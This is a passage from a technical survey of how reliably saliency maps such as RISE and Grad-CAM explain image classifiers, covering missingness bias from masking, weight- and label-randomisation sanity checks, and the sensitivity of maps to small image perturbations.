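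The check covered only a few forecasts, and its numbers don't apply directly to image classifiers with a 7 by 7 grid. Koprolin and colleagues also changed the formula. They subtract the average output from each output and the average mask from each mask before multiplying the two, which removes the error from uneven coverage. The original formula would probably have needed more masks to reach the same agreement.

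Brunke and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are unreliable and that nobody should use the current ones in practice. Their results don't justify rejecting every RISE map, because a user can detect random error by rerunning the method. But they show that the standard number of masks doesn't guarantee a reliable map, and that a published map needs at least one repeat run to support it.

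### What the network does with masked images

Image classifiers normally learn from complete photographs, but RISE tests them on images with half of the content dimmed or missing. The map therefore partly reflects how the network behaves on unfamiliar images, and using more masks can't correct this error.

Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this behaviour in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, its predictions had little connection to the original photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of important evidence can't be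 the whole explanation.

A second experiment supports this: when Jain and colleagues retrained the network on photographs with half of the patches removed at random, its answers changed much less often. Vision transformers can also avoid much of the problem, because a program can leave out the tokens of hidden patches instead of painting over them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of partly masked photographs that vision transformers classified correctly in this way, while ResNet-50 gave plausible but wrong answers.

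The same kind of error can affect a medical diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A method that scores regions by hiding them could then rate those irrelevant parts as important, because showing them restores the correct answer.

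None of these three papers tested RISE. Their masks had hard edges, and the crossword puzzles and mazes suggest that the edges were part of the problem. RISE's smooth masks add no such edges, so the effect is probably weaker. They also dim many areas instead of hiding them. In a small test on 50 photographs, Sakowicz found that a network still ranked the correct class first in 90% of cases when the whole picture was dimmed to 40% of its original brightness. A dimmed picture is a less unusual input for the network than one with hidden areas, but a mask value of 0.4 also hides much less than one would expect from the number.

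The fill still influences the map when the masks are smooth. Brunke and colleagues show this with the bird photograph described earlier and with another photograph, where changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. They point out that no fill is completely neutral, because even an input of all zeros activates parts of ResNet-50, whose layers add constants.

Innani and colleagues warn that in medical images, random masks may not match realistic regions of tissue. On a microscope slide, a soft-edged square can cut through a gland and leave a shape that no real sample contains. RISE averages the network's response to that shape with all the others.

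*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes RISE+, a version of RISE that estimates how normal each masked image looks and gives unusual ones less weight. The map then also depends on a judgement about what counts as a normal image. Because fewer masks have much influence on the average, the weighting may also increase the random error that using many masks was meant to reduce.

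## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

Running RISE twice on the same photograph reveals random error, but a map can be the same every time without depending on the network. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can clearly outline a bird without using a network. Someone who saw that outline next to the label "junco", a small songbird, could easily mistake it for an explanation of the label.

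*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that detect such maps. Both compare the map from a trained network with the map from a network that has not learned the same things. If the two maps are alike, neither can explain what the trained network learned. The paper tested Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and several methods that give every pixel its own value, but not RISE.

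### Scrambling the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues first made maps with the trained network. They then replaced the weights of its top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and made the maps again. They left that layer random, randomized the block of layers below it, and continued downwards until no learned weights remained. This procedure, which they call cascading randomization, took 17 steps, and they made new maps after each one.

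In a second version, they scrambled one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. This shows which layers a map depends on. For example, a map that changes only when the early layers are scrambled would give little information about how the late layers distinguish between classes.

They measured how much a map had changed by computing its rank correlation with the original map, both with and without the signs of the values. Without signs, a pixel that counted strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counted strongly for it. For the ImageNet photographs, they also used structural similarity, which compares two maps window by window, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

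### Training on scrambled labels

The other test trains networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures. The networks could only do this by memorising the pictures, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures.

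In their medical example, if the map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

This result is harder to interpret than the result of scrambling the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says a good method should give irrelevant maps for a network trained on shuffled labels, because the network should have learned nothing meaningful. But a network that memorises digits still has to respond to their strokes, since the rest of an MNIST picture is black. A faithful map could therefore mark the digit whether the labels were correct or shuffled. The difference should lie in which strokes count for the label and which count against it.

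### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps both changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The Grad-CAM maps also became more disconnected when the network had trained on shuffled labels.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for the same network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did visibly change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

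The results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on whether the rank correlation included the signs of the attributions. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's difference from a blank image by its average gradient over a series of images leading from the blank one to the photograph. With both methods, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the correlation without signs reflected this. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps no longer matched the originals in which parts of the outline they marked as evidence for the class.

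The outline survives because the gradients are multiplied by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the first two are black background. Gradients of 0.3, -0.2, 0.5 and -0.4 give a map of 0, 0, 0.5 and -0.4. Random gradients of -0.7, 0.1, -0.6 and 0.2 give 0, 0, -0.6 and 0.2. Both maps mark the same two pixels, with opposite signs. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are, and that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

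### Why some maps resemble edge drawings

Adebayo and colleagues showed the maps for three photographs beside the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the test, resembled that output most. These maps look plausible because an object's edges usually lie where a viewer expects the evidence to be, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias.

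They also worked out why edges appear in one very simple network. It applies a single 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU to a grey image and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient of this sum at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m} \, w_{km}.$$

Here $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights, and $a$ is 0 at positions where the filter's result was negative and 1 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active ($a = 1$). This pattern is the same everywhere on an evenly lit wall, so every pixel there has the same gradient. The pattern differs at an edge, so the edge stands out in the map.

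Gradients can mark an edge in an image even when the filter is untrained. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, with the end values continuing on both sides. An untrained filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by -1, the pixel itself by 0.5 and its right neighbour by 0.2, then adds the products. The result is negative everywhere except at the two pixels next to the edge, where it is 0.5 and 2.5. If negative results are set to zero and the rest are summed, the gradients of that sum with respect to the six pixels are 0, -1, -0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which are nonzero only around the edge.

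Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. The argument also can't explain why the methods differ, because plain gradients mark edges in this small network too, yet passed the tests on large networks. For guided backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues cite a more specific explanation from theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method seems to recover part of the input picture even when the weights are random.

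### How similar two smooth maps look

Grad-CAM passes the test, but that result depends on how one measures similarity. In Adebayo and colleagues' plot of structural similarity for Inception v3, Grad-CAM is near the top, close to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and it would have failed along with them if structural similarity had been the only measure.

Part of the reason is how the measure treats smooth maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, give its formula for one window of two maps $A$ and $B$:

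$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,s_{AB}}{C_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}.$$

The first factor compares the average values $m$ in the window. The second compares the patterns, using the variances $s^2$ and the covariance $s_{AB}$. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. If the patterns are unrelated, $s_{AB}$ is zero and the second factor becomes

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}.$$

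Binder and colleagues show that pure noise gets very low similarity scores, while a smooth map gets high ones. Adebayo and colleagues used windows of 5 by 5 pixels and scaled their maps to run from -1 to 1, for which the usual value of $C_2$ is 0.0036. For two unrelated noisy maps, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second factor in the similarity score is then 0.02.

Grad-CAM's last grid in Inception v3 has 8 by 8 cells, each about 37 pixels wide. If one map rises by 0.3 from a cell to its right-hand neighbour, and the other rises by 0.3 from a cell to the one below it, the patterns are as unrelated as the noise. But the second factor is 0.93, because the values hardly change within five pixels. Regions that ReLU has set to zero in both maps score 1.

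Adebayo and colleagues tested their similarity measures on unrelated maps and found values very close to zero. But they compared maps from gradients, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input with random pixel noise. None of these is smooth, so the test doesn't give a baseline for Grad-CAM's smooth maps. A better baseline would be the similarity between Grad-CAM maps from two different random networks.

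Smoothness is probably only part of the reason. The Grad-CAM patch probably still covered much of the bird after scrambling, even though its shape had changed. If the patch had moved elsewhere in the picture, the first factor would have been close to zero in both its old and new positions. Guided Grad-CAM also provides some indirect evidence, since it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture. If Grad-CAM had gone dark over the bird, the bird would have disappeared from the product, but Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in Guided Grad-CAM.

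### Newer figures for Grad-CAM

Rank correlation doesn't contain these constants. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) reports it for Grad-CAM maps from a MobileNetV2 trained to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, with a test accuracy of about 99%. Saini and Manikandan scrambled the model's weights from the top layer down and compared the resulting maps with the originals. The table also shows SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the photograph.

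| Layers scrambled so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four blocks below that | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Four more (middle) | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Four more (early) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM maps changed much more than SmoothGrad maps when only the top of the network was randomized. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, since much of its map reflects the image rather than what the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues had seen SmoothGrad maps change substantially, but in the test with shuffled labels and on much simpler images.

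The Grad-CAM correlation never reached zero. Two unrelated maps on a 7 by 7 grid typically have a rank correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, and an average over 40 unrelated pairs would usually be within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.18 would therefore be clear evidence of remaining agreement if the 40 photographs were independent. But all of them showed apple leaves, so the maps could easily happen to highlight the same part of the frame. The check also covered only one architecture.

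### What scrambling leaves intact

Even for a method that passes, a correlation of 0.39 after scrambling the classifier is plausible, because the layers below it are intact. In MobileNetV2, scrambling the classifier changes only Grad-CAM's weights, not the feature maps. Where the filters respond strongly, a random weighted sum tends to be far from zero, and ReLU keeps the places where it is positive. The new map therefore tends to mark areas with strong responses, as the original did.

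Binder and colleagues make this argument precise for a single unit with random weights. They consider two groups with the same number of inputs, where every value in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most about 6%. Strong responses in the layers below therefore usually remain dominant, even when the layer that combines them is random.

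Binder and colleagues also demonstrate this on VGG16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and scrambling the rest with five different sets of random numbers. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. All five times, the maps still marked features such as faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while surfaces such as a lake or a lawn stayed dark. They argue that this is correct behaviour, because if the lower layers don't respond to something, the layers above can't use it.

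Scrambling one layer at a time has a further problem in ResNets, whose skip connections carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. If the output changes little, a faithful map should change little too, so a method could do better on the test only by adding noise.

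For this reason, Binder and colleagues reject the common practice of ranking methods by how much their maps change. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better when they blurred the regions each map rated highest and measured how far the probability fell. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' basic principle, but would use the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map at all.

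The objection about intact lower layers can't explain guided backpropagation's result, because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. The objection does weaken any conclusion from the first few steps of a top-down test, so the last row of the table above is more informative than the first, and it favours Grad-CAM.

### RISE after randomisation

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, included RISE in a randomisation test of a small vision transformer, comparing maps from the trained network with maps from a fully randomised one. The test used 28 images, four from each of seven medical collections, and maps of 14 by 14 patches. The table shows three of the comparison measures, each with the value that unrelated maps would have.

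| Measure | RISE | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.628 | Depends on the maps |
| Rank correlation | -0.076 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Overlap of top 10% of patches | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.225 | About 0.10 |

The RISE maps hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but they had nothing in common with the originals by the other two measures. The order of the three methods also reversed depending on the measure. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity but kept the largest overlap of top patches.

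Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists as vectors. For two maps with correlation $\rho$, whose standard deviation is the same fraction $r$ of their mean, it equals

$$\frac{1 + \rho r^2}{1 + r^2}.$$

If the values vary around zero, as in a signed pixel map, $r$ is very large and the cosine similarity is close to $\rho$. In a RISE map, however, even an irrelevant pixel gets a score equal to the model's average output, so all the values are positive and may lie close together. With $r = 0.03$, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 0.999, as in the table, and two maps with exactly opposite patterns would still reach 0.998. These values come almost entirely from the background level that both maps share, and Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity for smooth,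 non-negative maps.

A random network makes the problem worse. Its output often hardly depends on the picture, so every mask gets nearly the same weight and the RISE map is almost flat. A nearly flat map has a high cosine similarity with any other nearly flat map.

The rank correlation and the overlap suggest that RISE passes, but Angelakis used only 128 masks per map, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 in the RISE paper. With so few masks, two runs on the same trained network might also produce unrelated rankings. In the same study, RISE maps had a rank correlation of only 0.011 with the effect of hiding each patch, so they may have been mostly noise. A proper test would need to measure, as a control, the agreement between two RISE runs on the unchanged network with different masks. The two networks being compared should also get different masks, because using the same ones would make the maps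 look more alike by leaving the same coverage noise in both.

A better reason to expect RISE to pass is that its formula uses the picture only through the network's outputs and never multiplies the map by the picture. Outlines therefore can't enter a RISE map the way they enter a gradient-times-input map. If two networks give different probabilities for the masked images, their maps will normally differ even without sampling error.

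A related method has also passed this test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) tested a method that uses masks produced by a trained model instead of RISE's random masks, and found that the maps became less similar to the originals as more layers of the classifier were randomized. This is encouraging for methods that hide parts of the image, but it isn't a test of RISE.

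### Whether the test pictures decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a sound method can fail the test because of the pictures used. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background, so a map from a trained network should mark the digit, and a map from a random network probably will too. The two maps then look alike whatever method produced them. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet photographs, because these often have one centred object.

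They designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a network with random weights. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle to some images and an empty circle to others, and left the rest unchanged. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy.

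The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from the first group of classes, here the espresso, determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

Yona and Greenfeld compared plain gradients with guided backpropagation. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the paired photographs, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso. So guided backpropagation did depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in such tests to prefer plain gradients.

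Their evidence consists of example maps, without a measure of similarity, and doesn't include Grad-CAM or RISE. It refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model, but it doesn't show that the method is useful on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stay the same. The espresso result is also compatible with Selvaraju and colleagues' earlier finding that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost indistinguishable. The fine-tuned network had learned to ignore the baboon, whereas a network that recognises both cats and dogs responds to both animals. Guided backpropagation may show which features a network responds to, but not which of them it uses for a particular class.

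Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more generally that a failed test reflects the method, the network and the task together. The same caution should apply to a passed test. A developer who wants to use Grad-CAM on chest X-rays learns more from scrambling the X-ray classifier's weights than from test results on bird photographs.

### Revised versions of the test

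Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight-scrambling test. They accept three criticisms of the test, about how it processes maps before comparing them, the order in which it scrambles layers, and how it measures similarity. Dropping the signs matters most for methods such as integrated gradients, which passes the test only if the signs are kept. Scaling each map by its smallest and largest values is also risky because one extreme pixel can change the scale of the whole map. To avoid leaving lower layers intact, they recommend scrambling from the bottom up, or comparing the trained network only with a completely random one.

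The first new test, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), is meant to stop noisy methods from scoring well merely because random noise differs from map to map. It adds slight noise to the picture 50 times, averages the resulting maps, and then compares the trained network's average map with the scrambled network's. As expected, this made gradient-based maps more similar across the two networks, while the similarity for guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to account for only a small part of the differences.

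The second test, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The entropy is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread over many. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the network becomes completely random:

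$$\frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

If the trained network's map fills two bins equally (entropy 0.69) and the random network's map fills eight equally (entropy 2.08), the score is 2. A positive score counts in the method's favour, on the reasoning that a network that has learned nothing should give a less informative map.

This avoids the bias of similarity measures, but a histogram doesn't show where the values are. A method could draw the same outline of the bird for both networks, add some noise for the random one, and get a positive score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes guided backpropagation as behaving much like this, with maps that become noisier under scrambling but keep clear edges. Efficient MPRT could therefore give a positive score to the behaviour that the original test was meant to expose.

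Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten attribution methods, using VGG16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a smaller network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every case. For Grad-CAM and RISE, rank correlation or the overlap of the brightest cells, compared with a control, is easier to interpret than either new score.

### What a pass proves

A method meant to explain what a network learned must pass a randomisation test, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the bare minimum. But the test is easy to pass. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and overlay the resulting numbers on the photograph. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but none of these maps would explain anything.

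Passing these tests also does not rule out an error that affects trained and random networks alike. Averaging the gradients can move colour to the wrong cell in both, and the map will still change when the weights do. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found that it coloured a strip of the image that their network could not use.

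## Testing whether a map survives small changes to the image

One way to test a map is to change the image too slightly for anyone to notice and check that the map stays the same. A randomisation test instead changes the network and checks that the map changes too. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) examines whether an imperceptible change to the image can alter the map without changing the predicted label. Its example is a pathology image that a network classifies as malignant. A doctor might use the map to decide where to take a biopsy, and would have good reason to worry if a visually identical image got the same diagnosis with a different area marked.

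The study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, covered plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes the score back through the network by comparing each unit's response with its response to a reference image. The study didn't include Grad-CAM or RISE, so its results don't apply directly to either.

### Searching for a change that moves the map

Write $I(x)$ for the map of image $x$, and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The problem is to find

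$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i,$$

with the predicted label unchanged. $D$ measures how much the map has changed, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel value. Ghorbani and colleagues drop the signs of each map and divide it by its total, so only relative brightness counts.

They defined $D$ in three ways, each with a different aim. The first aim was to demote the pixels that ranked highest at the start. The second was to shift the map's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by brightness, as far as possible. The third was to move importance into a region chosen in advance. For each aim, the search takes 300 small steps in the direction that increases $D$ fastest and keeps the most successful image that still has its original label.

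They compared the maps from before and after the change by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in the top 1,000. In a 224 by 224 image, two unrelated maps would share about 20 of these pixels by chance.

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. When every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 300 of a map's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three kinds of map. Targeted changes of the same size altered the maps much more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the brightest part of the map moved to a cloud above the truck, though the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, but targeted changes altered its maps substantially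 too.

The overlap measure makes the effect of random noise look worse than it is, because it counts a miss whether a bright pixel is replaced by its neighbour or by one on the other side of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The truck example is more serious because the map highlighted a different object.

### Why small changes add up

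A gradient map changes when the gradient does, and how fast that happens depends on the curvature of the score $S$. For a small change,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient at each pixel changes with the value of every pixel. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $H$ is zero and every image has the same gradient map.

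The simplest curved model is $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a curved function $g$. The relative change in the gradient at any pixel is then

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

The size of $w \cdot \delta$ can grow with the number of pixels. Suppose the $d$ weights are equally large and their squares add up to 1, so each is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. If every pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up to $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. That is $55\varepsilon$ for the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image, and $388\varepsilon$ for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 one. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ whatever the size of the image, which is why a targeted change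 does so much more than random noise of the same size.

This model is a little too simple, because every pixel in the map changes by the same factor, and dividing by the total removes that change. Moving colour from one place to another takes at least two units.

For example, suppose one unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the left half of an image, and another does the same for the right half. Within each unit, the weights are equal and their squares sum to 1. Both sums start at 1, and each unit adds half the square of its sum to the score, so the gradient in each half is proportional to that half's sum. If every value on the left rises by 0.002 and every value on the right falls by 0.002, the sums in a 32 by 32 image become 1.08 and 0.92, and the left half of the map is 17% brighter than the right. In a 224 by 224 image, the sums become 1.55 and 0.45, and the left half is more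 than three times as bright as the right.

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute for ReLU during the search, and the resulting images also disturbed the maps of the original networks. Maps for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, were harder to disturb than those for ImageNet, as the argument implies. But the two datasets were tested with different networks, so image size may not be the only reason.

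### Is the map or the network fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues note that a gradient map may correctly show the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at both the original and the altered image. In that case, the fragility is in the network, not the map.

*SAM* (2020) supports this reading. It compared ordinary classifiers with robust ones, which are trained to keep their predictions when someone alters the image slightly. Adding the same random noise to the images changed the robust classifiers' gradient maps far less by all three similarity measures. The formula for the maps was the same, so the difference must come from the networks.

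If the network is at fault, it should be trained differently, and a steadier kind of map could hide a real weakness. A better method might fix the problem if the method is at fault. In either case, a doctor can't rely on the map to choose a biopsy site, because a map can correctly show how the network responds to tiny changes without showing which tissue led to the diagnosis. Covering each of the two marked areas in both images would help show whether the network had switched from one area to the other.

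### Adding a constant to the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which the network can't be to blame. They added a constant $m$ to the input and changed the constant $b$ in each unit of the first layer to cancel it:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Every later calculation is then unchanged, so the two networks process every picture identically. If their maps differ, the difference must come from the method.

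In the main experiment, the first network received MNIST digits with black coded as 0 and white as 1, and the second received them with black coded as -1 and white as 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient-times-input did not. It assigns 0 to every pixel whose input is 0, so only the white digit can appear in the first network's map, and only the black background can appear in the second's.

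Integrated gradients passed with a black reference image but failed with an all-zero one, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. The black reference also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to the image instead of a single number. The checkerboard appeared in the map, although it had no effect on the prediction.

The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or RISE, but the outcome follows from their formulas. Grad-CAM uses only feature maps and gradients from a late layer, which are the same in both networks, so its map doesn't change. Many convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, and for this to hold, the padding has to shift along with the pixels.

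RISE can fail this test because it hides pixels by setting them to 0, which is black in the first coding and white in the second. The two networks then receive different masked pictures and can produce different maps. Filling hidden pixels with a fixed colour instead of a fixed number avoids this.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, showed that someone can change a network to make its Grad-CAM maps misleading while keeping its accuracy. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose a variant of Grad-CAM meant to prevent this.

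### How Grad-CAM and RISE respond to noise

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured both methods directly. They applied small random changes to photographs and recorded the largest resulting change in the map,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big\| I(x+\delta) - I(x) \big\|.$$

The table shows averages over ResNet50 and VGG16 and two collections of photographs. Lower values mean steadier maps.

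| Method | Largest change in the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.041 |
| Occlusion | 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.002 |

RISE's lead is hard to interpret because the formula doesn't account for a map's contrast. The values of one RISE map described earlier ran only from 0.016 to 0.023, so even if the map reversed completely, no pixel would change by more than 0.007. The ranking of the methods also changed as the noise grew in a check on five photographs, although RISE stayed among the steadiest.

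Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the contrast problem by using only the ranking of pixels by brightness. They made 100 noisy copies of each photograph, computed a map for each copy, and marked the map's brightest pixels, for example the top 30%. A pixel counts as stable if it falls on the same side of this cutoff in clearly more than 75% of the copies. They applied this test to 12 methods and five networks, using 100 photographs.

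RISE had the largest share of stable pixels of any method that works on the input image. Integrated gradients and most other pixel-level methods had almost none. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the best, but they compared only three methods, so the two results don't conflict. Grad-CAM also did well on the convolutional networks but poorly on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where RISE remained stable.

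The test may have overstated RISE's stability. If every noisy copy of the image got the same 6,000 masks, the maps all had the same errors from uneven mask coverage, which made them more alike. With fresh masks, RISE can produce different maps from one run to the next even when the photograph is unchanged.

The method also guarantees that no change to the photograph can move a stable pixel across the line if the change's length, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, is below 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made have a length of about 12, which is 120 times the limit. The guarantee covers only the combined vote of the noisy copies, not the single map that a user would normally make.

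### Evidence that they are less steady

*MACE* (2020) is less favourable to Grad-CAM. It measured how much a map's bright areas, those above a threshold, overlapped before and after adding noise to the image, rotating it, or changing its brightness or contrast. It reports that even minimal noise visibly changed the maps of popular methods. However, the paper was promoting its own alternative, and its measure is sensitive to small changes in smooth maps, where a slight dimming can take a wide area below the threshold.

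Attribution methods that hide parts of an image can also produce unstable maps. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to MNIST digits and found that the occlusion maps changed greatly even though the class probability barely changed. Maps from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on partly hidden images, changed just as much.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how much a RISE map can change. If a change to the image alters the network's output for each masked version by at most 0.01, the values in the exact map, which are averages of those outputs, also change by at most 0.01. This is reassuring for a network whose outputs vary smoothly. But Ghorbani and colleagues' condition keeps only the label of the complete image fixed, so the outputs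 for the masked versions could still change. A change of 0.01 could also completely alter a map whose values span only 0.007.

In experiments on tabular data and small images, RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP and CXPlain. The comparison probably puts RISE at a disadvantage. When the average output rises by 0.1, the RISE scores of all the features rise by about 0.1, and the measure counts this as a large change even though the pattern is the same. SHAP divides the output among the features, so the same rise adds only a little to each score. The main estimates also counted two inputs as similar if they were closer together than the median pair in the training data, a much looser standard than requiring the change to be invisible.

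### Whether coarseness buys stability

Grad-CAM and RISE may get good results because they average out noise. On a 7 by 7 grid, each Grad-CAM weight is the average of 49 gradients, which reduces independent errors by a factor of 7. RISE averages thousands of outputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues' results for random noise fit this explanation, since the individual bright pixels changed but the overall shape didn't. Averaging those gradient maps over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels would probably make them much steadier without revealing anything new about the network. Anani and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they applied each method to both the input image and the network's last grid. All the methods were steadier on the last grid. The comparison isn't perfect, because gradients at the last grid also pass through fewer layers.

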